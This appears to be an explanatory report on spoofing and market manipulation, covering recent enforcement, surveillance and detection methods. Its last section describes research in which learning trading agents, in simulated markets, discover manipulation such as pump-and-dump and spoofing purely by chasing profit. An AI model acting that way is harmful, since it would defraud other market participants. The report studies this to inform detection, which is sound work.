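In January 2025 Caroline Pham became the CFTC's acting chairman. She had often criticised what she and others called regulation by enforcement, in which an agency penalises firms for breaking rules it has never clearly set out. Under her "back-to-basics" policy the CFTC concentrated on fraud, manipulation and harm to small customers. It merged nine specialist task forces into two and closed about half of its open matters, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement* (2026). The agency also lost about a fifth of its staff, and by the end of the year it had one commissioner instead of the usual five.

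New CFTC enforcement cases fell from 56 in 2024 to 10 in 2025, according to *How CFTC Enforcement Shifted In 2025 And What's Next* (Payne and Newman, 2025). Six of the ten came from a drive to settle old compliance matters, such as poor record-keeping and late reports, and only four covered everything else.

In *Testimony Of CFTC Chairman Michael S. Selig*, Selig (2026), the new chairman, told Congress that he was working to "reinvigorate" the enforcement division and upgrade its surveillance tools. In May 2026 the CFTC (2026) fined Sidney Lebental $200,000 for spoofing Treasury futures on about 50 occasions and banned him from trading for one month. The agency therefore still brings spoofing cases, but this one is small by the standards of 2020.

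The SEC has changed in a similar way. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the agency's approach as "quality over quantity". In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the SEC brought 348 actions (SEC, 2026). Of these, 235 were new, down from 431 two years before, and the other 113 followed automatically from earlier convictions or orders. The SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion, about a third of it in penalties.

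The SEC's enforcement against spoofing has survived these cuts better than one might expect. The agency brought at least three spoofing cases in fiscal 2026, all against individuals. It settled two of them, with Artur Khachatryan over gains of about $374,000 and with Frank Cerisano over gains of $1.1 million. In a related kind of case, the SEC (2026) accused the day trader Harsh Patel of making more than $5 million by manipulating hundreds of shares.

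The third spoofing case was against Mingran Wang, the founder of a small Californian investment firm, Greenroots Capital Management. In June 2026 he pleaded guilty to securities fraud for spoofing more than 3,000 times, which earned him about $1.3 million, or a little over $400 each time. He faced up to five years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for 30 September. The SEC (2026) says that he spoofed more than 150 thinly traded American depositary receipts, which are American-traded certificates for foreign companies' shares. On two days in January 2023 he accounted for all of the trading in one of them. In simulations by Gu and colleagues, a false order moved the price furthest where there were few genuine orders, which may be why he chose such markets.

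### Britain, Europe and India

British regulators have mostly relied on fines and bans. In 2020 the FCA fined the fund manager Corrado Abbattista £100,000 and banned him from the industry for placing large misleading orders. In 2025 the Upper Tribunal upheld the FCA's bans on the three Mizuho traders who said they had been probing for hidden demand or hedging. Elsewhere in Europe, energy regulators have brought some of the cases. The French regulator fined the commodity trader Vitol €5 million in 2018 for manipulating a gas market.

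The largest recent case outside America concerns genuine trades rather than false orders. In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused Jane Street, a large American trading firm, of manipulating an index of Indian bank shares. In its leading example, from 17 January 2024, SEBI said that Jane Street bought about 44 billion rupees' worth of bank shares and futures in the morning, which pushed the index up. Meanwhile, Jane Street used options to place a bet 7.3 times as large that the index would fall. It later sold the shares and futures, the index dropped, and the profit on the options far exceeded the loss on the shares.

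Jane Street replied that this was ordinary arbitrage. Options had implied a different index price from the share market, and traders who buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one bring the two prices together. The main issue is the size of the options position. An arbitrageur normally keeps the two sides about equal, so it profits only from the price gap. Jane Street's options position was seven times as large as the other side, so it stood to gain a great deal if the index fell. But a firm can hold a large bet on a fall for lawful reasons, and SEBI would need to show that Jane Street made the purchases to move the index.

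SEBI's interim order froze 48.4 billion rupees (about $570 million) of alleged illegal gains and barred Jane Street from the market. The firm deposited the money, and SEBI lifted the bar later that month. In September 2025 Jane Street appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, complaining that SEBI had withheld documents the firm needed for its defence.

SEBI has also pursued spoofing specifically. In April 2025, again in an interim order, it accused the broker Patel Wealth Advisors of 621 instances of spoofing in 173 securities. The alleged gains were about 32 million rupees, less than a thousandth of the amount in the Jane Street case.

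### Crypto markets

Many crypto exchanges grew up with little supervision, and much of the manipulation prosecutors have found on them was meant to make a new token look popular. The usual method is wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to create false volume. In the Hydrogen Technology case, a bot also placed more than $300 million in spoof orders for the crypto company's own token. The company's chief executive, Michael Kane, pleaded guilty, and in 2024 a jury convicted its head of financial engineering, Shane Hampton. The judge sentenced Kane to nearly four years in prison and Hampton to nearly three. Both sentences were longer than those of the JPMorgan traders, although the scheme made only about $2 million.

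Later that year Liu Zhou, founder of MyTrade, admitted manipulating tokens on behalf of the companies that issued them. DOJ's *Founder of Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm “MyTrade” Pleads Guilty to Market Manipulation* calls it the first guilty plea by a crypto "market maker". Companies paid Zhou's firm to make markets look busy, which is different from the service market makers provide on a stock exchange. The CFTC opened no new crypto cases in 2025.

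### Do the penalties exceed the gains?

Spoofers who get caught almost always pay more than they gained, but a spoofer may not get caught. If spoofing earns G and detection costs F, including repayment of the gains, spoofing is profitable on average whenever the chance of detection is below G / F.

| Case | Gains | Total paid | Chance of detection below which spoofing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerisano | $1.12 million | $1.48 million | 76% |
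| Sarao | $12.9 million | $38.6 million | 33% |
| JPMorgan | $172 million | $920 million | 19% |
| Tower Research | $10.5 million | $67 million | 16% |

Under his settlement with the SEC (2026), Cerisano agreed to repay his gains with interest and pay a penalty of 30% of them. If spoofers faced no other consequences, spoofing would be profitable on average for anyone with at least a one-in-four chance of escaping. According to Chmiel (2025), in *How One Trader's Spoofing Scheme Cost Him $357K in Penalties*, Ryan Cole made about $234,000 by spoofing options and paid $357,000. He would have needed about a 34% chance of escaping to break even.

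Nobody knows the real chance of detection, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near 76%. Traders also risk more than money. Smith and Nowak went to prison, and a trader who loses a career at a bank may lose far more than any fine. But the table includes only the gains that investigators identified, and prison terms have often been short. A judge in Massachusetts sentenced one trader to 30 days for his part in a manipulation conspiracy and ordered him to forfeit just over $1 million, according to DOJ's *Securities Trader Sentenced for Market Manipulation Conspiracy*. DOJ's *Weymouth Man Sentenced for Market Manipulation Conspiracy* describes a defendant who had to forfeit $7.75 million but spent only three months in prison, followed by nine months of home detention.

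Mingran Wang seems to have weighed the legal risk of spoofing. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Parallel DOJ and SEC Spoofing Actions* (2026), investigators found notes on his computer that described a possible monetary penalty as the worst case and civil charges as the most likely outcome. He began spoofing in October 2021, a year after JPMorgan's settlement and after several traders had been convicted. He was wrong to expect no criminal charge, but the earlier cases had evidently not deterred him.

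That case involves only one man, and traders who were deterred from spoofing don't appear in enforcement cases. The best evidence that enforcement works comes from Brogaard, Li and Yang, who found that SEC announcements of legal action reduced spoofing.

### Who gets caught

Court records are a poor guide to spoofing as a whole, because they describe only the traders who were caught. Many of them were careless. Wang wrote down that the "most important thing is to hide" and kept the note. Cerisano carried on through other brokers after one had warned him and closed his account. At JPMorgan and Tower Research, colleagues took part and could later testify. Coscia had told a programmer what he wanted. Prosecutors apparently lacked direct evidence of what Flotron intended, and the jury acquitted him. Prosecutors therefore have an incentive to choose cases in which the defendant left a clear record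 of intent. A trader who worked alone and wrote nothing down would be less likely to appear in court records, even if surveillance had detected the orders.

Even careless spoofing schemes lasted a long time. Khachatryan's ran for two years, Wang's for three, Cerisano's for four and the one at JPMorgan for eight. Some of that time predates modern surveillance systems, but Wang's and Cerisano's cases are recent. Enforcement targets have also changed since 2020, from banks and trading firms to people trading for themselves. Banks may now behave better, or smaller agencies may prefer simpler cases, and the case counts are consistent with both explanations.

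### Too much enforcement or too little?

Critics of heavy enforcement have had some support from the courts. In 2025 a federal court dismissed a CFTC fraud case against Traders Global and penalised the agency for "willful and bad faith conduct". That case did not involve spoofing. Logista's defence raised a concern, shared by honest traders, that an expert can make ordinary cancellations look sinister in hindsight. An investigation can cost a firm years of legal fees even when it ends in a dismissal.

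In *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, Hodgkins argues that the SEC's new priorities have drastically reduced enforcement and ended its long tradition of punishing technical violations to prevent worse ones. Scotiabank's compliance staff, for example, knew about the spoofing and did not stop it. Such staff have less reason to act if the regulator no longer penalises poor supervision.

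Complaints about regulation by enforcement are strongest where the rules were unclear, as they were for much of the crypto industry. They are weaker for spoofing, because Congress expressly banned it and its definition has survived the main court challenges. Pham and Selig both say that manipulation remains a priority. But the CFTC may lack the capacity to pursue spoofing cases, which can require investigators to reconstruct years of orders and cancellations, because it now has far fewer staff.

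## How is manipulation detected, and how well?

Surveillance systems search the stream of orders for patterns that look like manipulation. When a system finds one, it raises an alert, and a person decides whether there is an innocent explanation. Honest cancellations vastly outnumber spoofs, so most alerts are false. Linking orders to the same trader is also hard, because few organisations have the data to do it.

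### Who can see which orders

Exchanges sell data feeds that list orders, cancellations and trades without names. A researcher with the most detailed feed can see that someone cancelled a large buy order just after someone sold 20 lots at the best ask, but can't tell whether the same person did both.

| Observer | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Displayed orders and all trades on an exchange | Who placed any order |
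| A broker | Its own customers' orders, with names | The same customers' orders through other brokers |
| An exchange | Every order on its own market, and which member firm sent it | Orders on other markets, and often the customer behind the member firm |
| The SEC | Orders for shares and options across American markets | Futures orders in the same database |

Tao, Day and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* that a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers after a trade, mainly sees the broker's code. That code is the same for all of the broker's customers. Brokers can tell their customers apart but may see only part of what each one does. When one of Frank Cerisano's brokers closed his account and he carried on elsewhere, the new brokers could see only what he did through them.

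### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of stock and option orders across US markets, gives regulators their widest view of trading. SEC staff can use it to compare orders that reached different exchanges through different brokers.

Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stronger financial regulation, described what the audit trail makes possible in a letter to the SEC. In 2022 the SEC accused Billimek and Williams of a $47 million front-running scheme. Williams allegedly traded shortly before or while Billimek's employer placed large orders, then closed his positions once the price had moved. SEC staff used the audit trail to uncover the trades and work out how he had profited. Without it, they would have had to collect records from each broker to match one person's trades to another firm's parent orders. The letter also cites the case of Zachary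 Stevenson, whom the SEC accused of making more than $380,000 by spoofing.

The database's annual costs have grown well beyond the original estimate since the SEC approved the plan for it in 2016, partly because people trade more than expected, according to the SEC (2026). In July 2025 an appeals court struck down the SEC's funding model, mainly because the agency hadn't justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the temporary replacement, which divides the cost of each trade equally between the exchange and the brokers on the two sides.

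On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the database and fund it with money from Congress. It hopes to save more than $100 million a year (Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026)). At present 29 exchanges and associations run it jointly, and the public can comment on the proposal until 25 January 2027 (Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026)). Exchanges and brokers would still report substantially the same information, so the change should not by itself make spoofing harder to find. But some older audit trails are no longer in use, so the SEC would have little to fall back on if Congress provided too little money.

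The SEC's decision earlier in 2026 to permanently stop collecting personally identifiable information in the database may matter more for investigators. It followed years of complaints about privacy. The head of the American Securities Association, which led the opposition, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". Investigators looking for spoofing don't need a trader's name at first, but they need to know whether two orders came from the same trader. A code that stays the same for one customer at every broker is enough. If a customer's code differs between brokers, investigators have to ask each broker who its customer was, which takes longer and works only once they already suspect someone.

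### Suspicious-order reports in Europe and Britain

Regulators in the EU and Britain rely heavily on reports from firms. Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires exchanges to monitor their markets and report suspicious orders and trades to the national regulator without delay. Firms that arrange or execute trades professionally have the same duty. Reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The duty covers orders that never traded, which is essential for detecting spoofing because a successful spoofer cancels the false orders before they trade.

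Each report describes only what one firm saw, but the regulator can combine several. A broker might report a customer for repeated cancellations, while an exchange reports the same trading from its own records.

Reporting also depends on firms being willing to report their own traders and best customers. Scotiabank's compliance staff, for example, failed to stop spoofing they knew about. Some firms may instead have an incentive to report too much, because a regulator can punish a firm for missing manipulation but is unlikely to punish it for sending a weak report. The regulator then has to sort through the weak reports.

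### What the programs look for

The spoofer described earlier sold 20 lots at the ask by displaying a false order to buy 300. In an exchange's records, with invented times, the episode would look like this:

| Time | Event in the trader's account |
|---|---|
| 10:14:02.10 | Offers to sell 20 lots at $20.03 |
| 10:14:03.40 | Bids for 300 lots at $20.01 |
| 10:14:04.05 | Sells the 20 lots |
| 10:14:04.10 | Cancels the bid for 300 lots |

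A surveillance program turns these four lines into a few numbers:

| Signal | In this episode | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cancelled order compared with the one that traded | 15 times as large | The trader wanted to buy much more than to sell |
| Lifetime of the large order | 0.7 seconds | The price changed and the order was out of date |
| Fill rate | 20 of 20 lots sold, none of 300 bought | The large order was at the back of a long queue |
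| Cancellation after an opposite trade | 0.05 seconds later | The sale was a sign that the price was rising |
| Order-to-trade ratio | 320 lots ordered for 20 traded | The trader is a market maker |

The order-to-trade ratio is the weakest of these signals, because an honest market maker may cancel dozens of orders for each trade. The timing of a cancellation is more informative. A market maker who has just sold 20 lots usually wants to buy some back, so withdrawing a bid at that moment is odd. But the market maker may have withdrawn the bid only to raise it, so a good detection program also checks for a new, higher bid.

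Fill rates are most useful when the program compares two groups of orders from the same trader, as the prosecutors did with Coscia's small and large orders. This controls for some of the differences between traders' businesses.

### From an alert to a case file

Suppose the episode above raises an alert. An analyst at the exchange first replays the order book to see what other traders could see. If the best bid had already held 5,000 lots, another 300 would hardly have changed the imbalance, and the analyst might close the alert. But the best bid held only 200 lots, so the order changed the book a great deal.

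The analyst then searches the account's history. Suppose the trader placed 40 such large orders in a month, always opposite a small one, and none of the large orders traded. If each had a 30% chance of trading, like the trader's other orders, the probability that all 40 would go unfilled is 0.7⁴⁰, or less than one in a million. This figure overstates the evidence, because large orders behind a long queue trade less often than small ones, and 40 orders placed in similar conditions are not 40 independent tests. The pattern still needs an explanation.

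The exchange then considers innocent explanations, such as that the trader was hedging a position on another exchange or reacting to news. It can ask the member firm, which can ask the trader. If the answer doesn't fit the records, the exchange can discipline the member or refer the matter to the regulator.

The regulator's investigators can collect evidence that order books don't contain, such as messages, instructions to programmers and records from other brokers, and they can interview the trader. Intent often becomes clear only at this stage, as it did when Coscia's programmer testified. To complete a case, investigators usually have to show both the pattern of orders and reason to believe that the trader never wanted the large orders to be filled.

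### Why most alerts are false

Spoofing is probably a tiny fraction of all order activity, which limits how useful even a very accurate detector can be. Suppose an exchange examines 10 million order sequences, 100 of which are spoofing, using a detector that catches 95% of spoofs and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest sequences. It would flag 95 spoofs and about 10,000 honest sequences, so less than 1% of its alerts would be correct.

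In general, if a fraction π of sequences are spoofing, the detector catches a fraction d of them, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, then

share of alerts that are right = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

If one sequence in 100,000 is a spoof, f would have to fall to about 0.001% for half the alerts to be right. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here because a program that never raised an alert would be correct about 99.999% of the sequences but detect no spoofs.

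Reviewing the 10,095 alerts at five minutes each would take one reviewer about 105 eight-hour days, so exchanges rarely want to treat every alert as a separate case.

One remedy is a second test based on different evidence. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts but only 1% of the false ones, about 86 true and 100 false alerts remain, so nearly half of those remaining are true. The second test has to be independent of the first, because two programs that both react to quick cancellations will make many of the same mistakes.

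Counting the alerts on each account can help even more, because spoofers usually spoof repeatedly. Suppose the 10 million sequences come from 10,000 accounts with 1,000 each, and four traders did all the spoofing, 25 times each. An honest account then has about one false alarm on average, while each spoofer has about 25 alerts. If false alarms occurred at random, the chance that any honest account had ten or more would be roughly one in a thousand. A reviewer could start with the four accounts that have the most alerts and ignore nearly all the others.

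False alarms don't occur at random, however. A market maker whose ordinary strategy resembles spoofing will set off the same alert every day, so it will also rise to the top when alerts are counted by account. Reviewers can learn to recognise these firms, but they then risk ignoring one that has started to spoof. Counting by account also misses a trader who spoofs only once, though it suits recent American cases such as that of Mingran Wang, who spoofed more than 3,000 times. The method requires linking orders to accounts, which researchers can't do with public data.

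### The shortage of known examples

A detection program learns best from labels that record which past orders were spoofs and which were honest. Real labels are scarce. Golmohammadi and colleagues attribute this to the cost of labelling, which usually requires auditors to investigate, and to the very small share of trades that are fraudulent. *Detecting spoofing in high frequency trading using machine learning techniques*, by Veryzhenko, Nasrallah and Garcia, repeats these reasons. Tao and colleagues add that the few regulatory cases don't contain enough information to train a program.

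Some researchers use prosecuted cases as labeled examples of manipulation. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* notes that Do and Putniņš (2023) did this in *Detecting layering and spoofing in markets*. The labels come from real cases, in which investigators have usually examined the trader's intent as well as the orders. But the cases cover only traders whom the authorities caught, many of whom were careless, so a program trained on them may detect similar traders well but others poorly. The examples labeled honest are also uncertain, because they include any spoof that nobody noticed.

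Other researchers add invented spoofs to real data or simulate the whole market. They know every label, but the spoofs are only as realistic as their assumptions. A third group uses real data with no labels, so it can report what its program flagged but not how often the program was right.

### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model assumes that a market is in a state that nobody can observe directly, such as "normal" or "manipulated". Each state makes certain events more or less likely, and the market occasionally switches between states. The model uses the observed events to estimate the probability of each state.

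In an invented example, a normal market has a 0.1% chance of becoming manipulated at each step, and a manipulated market has a 90% chance of staying manipulated. A suspicious cancellation occurs in 2% of normal steps and 60% of manipulated ones. If the market is almost certainly normal at first, three consecutive suspicious cancellations raise the estimated probability of manipulation from 0.1% to 3%, then 46%, then 95%. One suspicious cancellation is weak evidence of manipulation, but several close together are hard to explain any other way. The estimate falls if ordinary events follow.

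Cao and colleagues (2015) built a model of this kind that allowed for several abnormal states, and found that it outperformed earlier methods on data with artificial manipulation. Lin and Yang (2025) write in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* that its main weakness is that computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This is a serious limitation for an order book, which has a price and a quantity at every level.

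### Classifiers trained on simulated spoofing

A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples of manipulative and legitimate orders. Veryzhenko and colleagues used one of the simplest methods, k-nearest neighbours. To classify a new order, the program finds the most similar orders in its training data and assigns the most common label among them. It compares features such as price, size, timing and how long the order lasted.

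The training data came from an artificial market with 1,000 traders who relied on estimates of the asset's value, 100 who followed buying or selling pressure in the order book, and one spoofer. They placed about 10.8 million orders over 50 simulated days, including 43,877 spoofs. The classifier missed 1.4% of the spoofs and wrongly flagged 0.0006% of the honest orders.

These are excellent results, but the task was fairly easy. One simulated spoofer followed one basic plan, and the list of traders includes no market makers, whose cancellations cause many false alarms on real exchanges. Veryzhenko and colleagues also ran the classifier on order records from Euronext Paris. Those records label each trader as high-frequency, mixed or slower but don't identify which orders were spoofs, so nobody can calculate the error rate there. The researchers found the method robust overall but sensitive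 to the details of its training data, which is a particular concern when those data come from a simulation.

More sophisticated classifiers don't always detect manipulation much better. In one early study that Veryzhenko and colleagues describe, neural networks and another learning method scored 56%, compared with 54% for older statistical techniques.

### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector mostly learns what normal trading looks like and flags whatever doesn't fit. Many use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a few numbers and then uses them to approximate the original. After training on normal trading, it reconstructs normal data well and unusual data badly, so the detector flags data with a large error. Researchers have used such a detector to look for share-price manipulation in Thailand.

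A drawback of programs that flag unusual trading is that such trading is often honest. A pension fund selling an exceptionally large holding is an anomaly, and so is trading in the first minute after a surprise interest-rate decision. If spoofing is common in a market, the program may also learn to treat it as normal.

Lin and Yang tried to reduce the problem with a small number of labels. They used Nasdaq records for Cisco, Tesla and Intel from 2 January 2015 and inserted artificial layering, with false orders spread over five price levels. Their program works in three steps:

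1. A first network learns to compress and rebuild the order book at all five levels.
2. A second network combines the result with standard measures, such as recent cancellations and price changes. Its training pulls examples of the same kind together and pushes spoofs away from honest orders, a technique called contrastive learning.
3. A standard anomaly detector learns the region that honest examples occupy and flags anything outside it.

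The second network needed only 388 labelled spoofs among about 1.24 million orders. In the test data, the best version of the program caught 95% of the manipulated orders, and 40% of the orders it flagged were manipulated. When the researchers trained the same network without the first step or the contrastive technique, these figures were 73% and 24%. A regulator with a few hundred confirmed spoofs could therefore gain a lot from using those examples, provided they resembled the spoofs it hoped to catch.

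The 40% figure depends heavily, however, on the share of manipulated orders in the test, which was about 5% (3,350 of 66,524). The results imply about 3,200 correct alerts and 4,700 false ones, so the program flagged about 7.5% of the honest orders. Lin and Yang deliberately treated a missed spoof as much worse than a false alarm. A stricter setting would have produced fewer false alarms but also caught fewer spoofs.

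In the same study, five of the six networks compared did worse at detecting false orders spread over several prices than false orders at one price. This is a reason to give detectors the whole order book and not only the best prices, although adding the extra data without the special training made most of the networks slightly worse.

### Working backwards from the spoofer's profit

Other researchers do without labels by asking which orders would have made sense for a spoofer. Tao and colleagues started from the fact that a spoofer has to trade to make money. If the spoofer is buying, the false sell orders shift the order book towards the sell side just before the purchase, and the book returns to normal once those orders are gone.

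A single change like this proves little, so the program takes the last hundred or so market orders and works out the distribution of the imbalance before each order, given the imbalance after it. It compares this distribution with two others, the long-run pattern for that share and the pattern the researchers' model predicts if someone is spoofing. It measures each difference by how much one distribution would have to be shifted to match the other. An alarm means that recent trading is closer to the spoofing pattern than to the long-run one.

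Tao and colleagues tried this on ten stocks, using a week of records from June 2017 supplied by TMX, the operator of the Toronto Stock Exchange. Most of the stocks had few or no alarms, and any alarms were isolated. The exception was the bank TD, which had many. When the researchers excluded periods when spoofing would be unprofitable under their model, only one significant alarm remained for TD.

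Because the records had no labels, nobody knows whether any of these alarms were correct. The method also assumes that the long-run pattern is free of spoofing, so it would tend to overlook a spoofer who was active throughout. Reviewers welcome a small number of alarms, but it could mean that there was little spoofing or that the program missed it.

*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books* (Fabre and Challet) applies similar reasoning to individual orders on the crypto exchange Coinbase. A small neural network forecasts the range of possible prices one second after an order arrives, based on the order's size, its distance from the best price, and recent orders and trades. For each large buy order, the program then estimates what a hypothetical trader who also wants to sell a small amount would expect to earn with and without the large order in the book. The estimate allows for fees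 and the risk that the large order trades. If the large order improves the expected result, the program marks it as suspicious.

Over four days in December, the program checked more than 88 million orders. It flagged 31% of large orders (at least $4,500) and 7% of all orders, or about 1.5 million a day, which is far too many for people to review.

The program tests whether an order could have helped a spoofer. A genuine order can have the same effect on other traders, so some of the 31% of large orders flagged on Coinbase may have been genuine. Fabre and Challet point to features that fit spoofing, such as bursts of suspicious orders with similar round sizes, which probably came from one trader. Suspicious orders were also larger and farther from the best price than others, and bigger price moves followed them. The price moves are weak evidence, though, because the program selects orders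 that it predicts will move the price, so they mainly show that its forecasts were good.

The data had no trader codes, so the researchers couldn't check whether the person who placed a large order was also selling. An exchange could check this in its own records and immediately discard most of the flags. The program takes less than 100 microseconds per order, so it is practical as a first filter.

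### Inferring what a trader wants

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that best explains observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward to produce behaviour. The inverse method is attractive for detecting spoofing because the legal question is similar, namely whether the trader wanted the order to trade.

In a very simple version, a trader's large order has reached the front of the queue, and the trader can keep it or cancel it. Let v be the value the trader places on having the order filled, with cancelling worth zero. People don't always choose the better option, so a common assumption is that

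probability of cancelling = 1 / (1 + eᵛ).

A trader who cancels 20% of the time has an estimated v of 1.4 and apparently wants the order to trade, while one who cancels 95% of the time has an estimated v of −2.9 and apparently wants to avoid trading. The full method makes the same kind of estimate from sequences of decisions, where an action may benefit the trader only several steps later. It could show, for instance, that a trader's large buy orders make sense only as a way to help small sell orders trade.

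The answer isn't unique, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour. A cautious market maker may also withdraw an order at the front of the queue, fearing that whoever trades with it has better information. To tell the two goals apart, the program needs to observe the trader in situations where they would lead to different choices. It also needs every order from one account, which rules out public data. Even a good estimate of v only describes behaviour, so a court would still want evidence of what the trader intended.

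### Would the published results hold up on a real exchange?

The error rates from the two studies with artificial labels apply only roughly to the earlier example of 100 spoofs among 10 million sequences, because both studies count single orders.

| Detector | Spoofs caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented example | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Veryzhenko and colleagues, simulated market | 99 | 60 | 62% |
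| Lin and Yang, artificial spoofs in Nasdaq data | 95 | 750,000 | 0.01% |

Most of the difference between the two results probably reflects how hard the tests were, so it doesn't show that the simple nearest-neighbour method is thousands of times better than the more elaborate one. The honest orders in Lin and Yang's test came from a real exchange and were highly varied, while those in the simulation came from only two types of programmed trader. The Nasdaq result is likely to be closer to what an exchange would get from a single program working without account codes.

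None of these studies measures how much real spoofing a working surveillance system misses. To find out, an exchange would need investigators to examine a random sample of the sequences that raised no alert. In the invented example, the 5 spoofs the detector missed are among nearly 10 million sequences without an alert, so investigators would have to check about two million to find one.

### Regulators' own AI tools

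In October 2026, US CFTC chairman Michael Selig said the agency was building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). Because the CFTC has fewer staff than before, a tool that ranks alerts or gathers the evidence for each one would probably help more than one that only generates more alerts.

Unlike the academic researchers, the CFTC can obtain records that identify accounts and can take real labels from its closed investigations, including cases in which a suspicious pattern turned out to be innocent. These innocent cases are especially valuable because they are the cases a program is most likely to misclassify, and they are seldom made public. But a tool trained mainly on past cases would be biased towards detecting careless traders, so the CFTC would still need methods that look for spoofing it has never prosecuted.

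## Can a trading algorithm learn to spoof without being told to?

Coscia and Mingran Wang planned their spoofing. A learning agent could arrive at the same pattern of orders without a plan, because spoofing sometimes makes money and the agent repeats whatever makes money. In 2022 a small program did this in a simulated market, but it is much less certain that one would do it on a real exchange.

### From a profit reward to a false order

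The seller in the earlier example has 2,000 shares and can sell them at once for $20.01 each or wait for a buyer at $20.03. If a Q-learning agent takes the seller's place, its reward is whatever it earns above the $20.01 price, which is $40 if a buyer comes and nothing if the agent gives up and sells at the bid. In this example, an offer at $20.03 finds a buyer 30% of the time when the book is balanced and 60% when it is buy-heavy. After enough practice, the agent's estimated reward for making the offer is $12 in a balanced book and $24 in a buy-heavy one.

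The agent occasionally tries a random action, which may be a bid for 300 lots. The bid earns nothing immediately, but it makes the book buy-heavy, and the best action in that state is worth $24. If γ is 0.99, Q-learning therefore moves its estimate of the bid's value part of the way towards 0.99 × $24, or $23.76. If it moves a tenth of the way each time, the estimate is $2.38 after the first try and passes $12 on the seventh. From then on, the agent usually places the large bid before it offers its shares.

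The agent learns to cancel in the same way. If it leaves the bid in the book after the sale, another trader occasionally sells it thousands of shares, which it has to resell at a loss. These losses lower its estimated value of leaving the bid below that of cancelling, so it starts to cancel, which is the last step in spoofing.

The finished program is a table of estimates, with no entry for what other traders believe. It lists the value of a large bid in a balanced book as $23.76, but not the reason for that value.

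This argument assumes that the agent can place and cancel orders on both sides of the order book, and that other traders in the training market respond to those orders. It also assumes that the agent tries the right sequence of orders and cancellations by chance often enough to learn that it is profitable.

### Early experiments

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) treats spoofing as a route-finding problem. A trader tries to build up holdings of two futures contracts in a rising market. Each square of a small grid represents a combination of holdings, and each completed trade moves the trader one square. The trader cannot enter one of the squares because nobody is willing to trade there.

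The trader's state is its square on the grid. It can buy or sell either contract, honestly or by spoofing, or do nothing. It loses 1 for each trade and gains 1 for reaching the target, and a spoof moves the obstacle to another square. From one starting square, the trader can reach the target with two spoofs but needs four trades if it trades honestly.

Spoofing was among the best actions in most squares. The researchers raised its cost to represent a fine, and at 4.53 it dropped out of the best strategy. Making spoofing unreliable was less effective, because it was still optimal in some squares even when it moved the obstacle only one time in ten. The researchers also modelled pinging, in which a trader sends orders and cancels them almost instantly to find hidden orders. A cost of 4.91 was enough to remove pinging from the best strategy.

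No agent discovered spoofing in this study, because the researchers supplied the spoofing action and its effect on the market, then computed the best strategy from complete knowledge of the rules. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) makes the same criticism. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues acknowledged that manipulation might not be optimal on other grids. Their model is useful for studying when a trader who already knows how to spoof would choose to do so.

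In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) gave the trading agent no ready-made manipulative actions. At each of 800 moments, the agent could buy one share at the best ask, sell one at the best bid, or do nothing. It traded with 900 programmed traders, which set prices by combining an estimate of fair value, the recent trend and random noise.

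The agent learned through a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The search started with 10,000 random lists of 800 actions each, ran each list through the artificial market, and scored it by trading profit. It kept the 400 best lists, recombined and randomly altered the others, and repeated this for 1,500 generations, or 15 million simulated markets.

In the winning list, the agent bought heavily at the start. Trend-followers pushed the price up further, and the agent then sold to them for more than it had paid. This is a pump-and-dump scheme, not spoofing. The agent could not have found spoofing because it had no waiting orders to cancel.

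Mizuta then repeated the search with prices that did not respond to the agent's trades, as in a test on historical data. This time the agent simply bought shares below their fair value. An agent trained on fixed past prices therefore can't learn to move the market. This offers little protection with agents that execute large orders, because they need to be trained on prices that respond to their trades.

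Mizuta ran the full search only once, and the programmed traders made the same random choices in every simulated market. The winning list may therefore have suited one particular sequence of events. One run is enough to show, as Mizuta argues, that manipulation can emerge from a search for profit, but not to estimate how often it would.

### A learner that found spoofing

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) examined the question more directly, using a simulated market. The market had 500 traders who placed random orders around a private valuation, 500 who bought or sold when the price differed from their valuation, and 10 fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the order book.

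Byrd first used a scripted spoofer to check that spoofing could be profitable in this market. The spoofer bought shares, placed large false bids to raise the price, and then sold. Over 1,160 simulated days, including 200 with the false orders switched off, it made money at the expense of the 10 book-readers. The other traders did slightly better than before, presumably because the book-readers had been profiting from them.

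These simulations also supplied examples for training a recogniser, a neural network that takes a trader's last 20 order actions and gives a score from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). Buying, bidding, selling and then cancelling the bids looks like spoofing, but the same actions in a different sequence may not. The recogniser needed to know only whether each action placed or cancelled an order, and whether that order was to buy or to sell. In a test on about 522,000 sequences, it missed one spoof and raised 36 false alarms. The test was easy, however, because all the spoofs came from the same scripted program.

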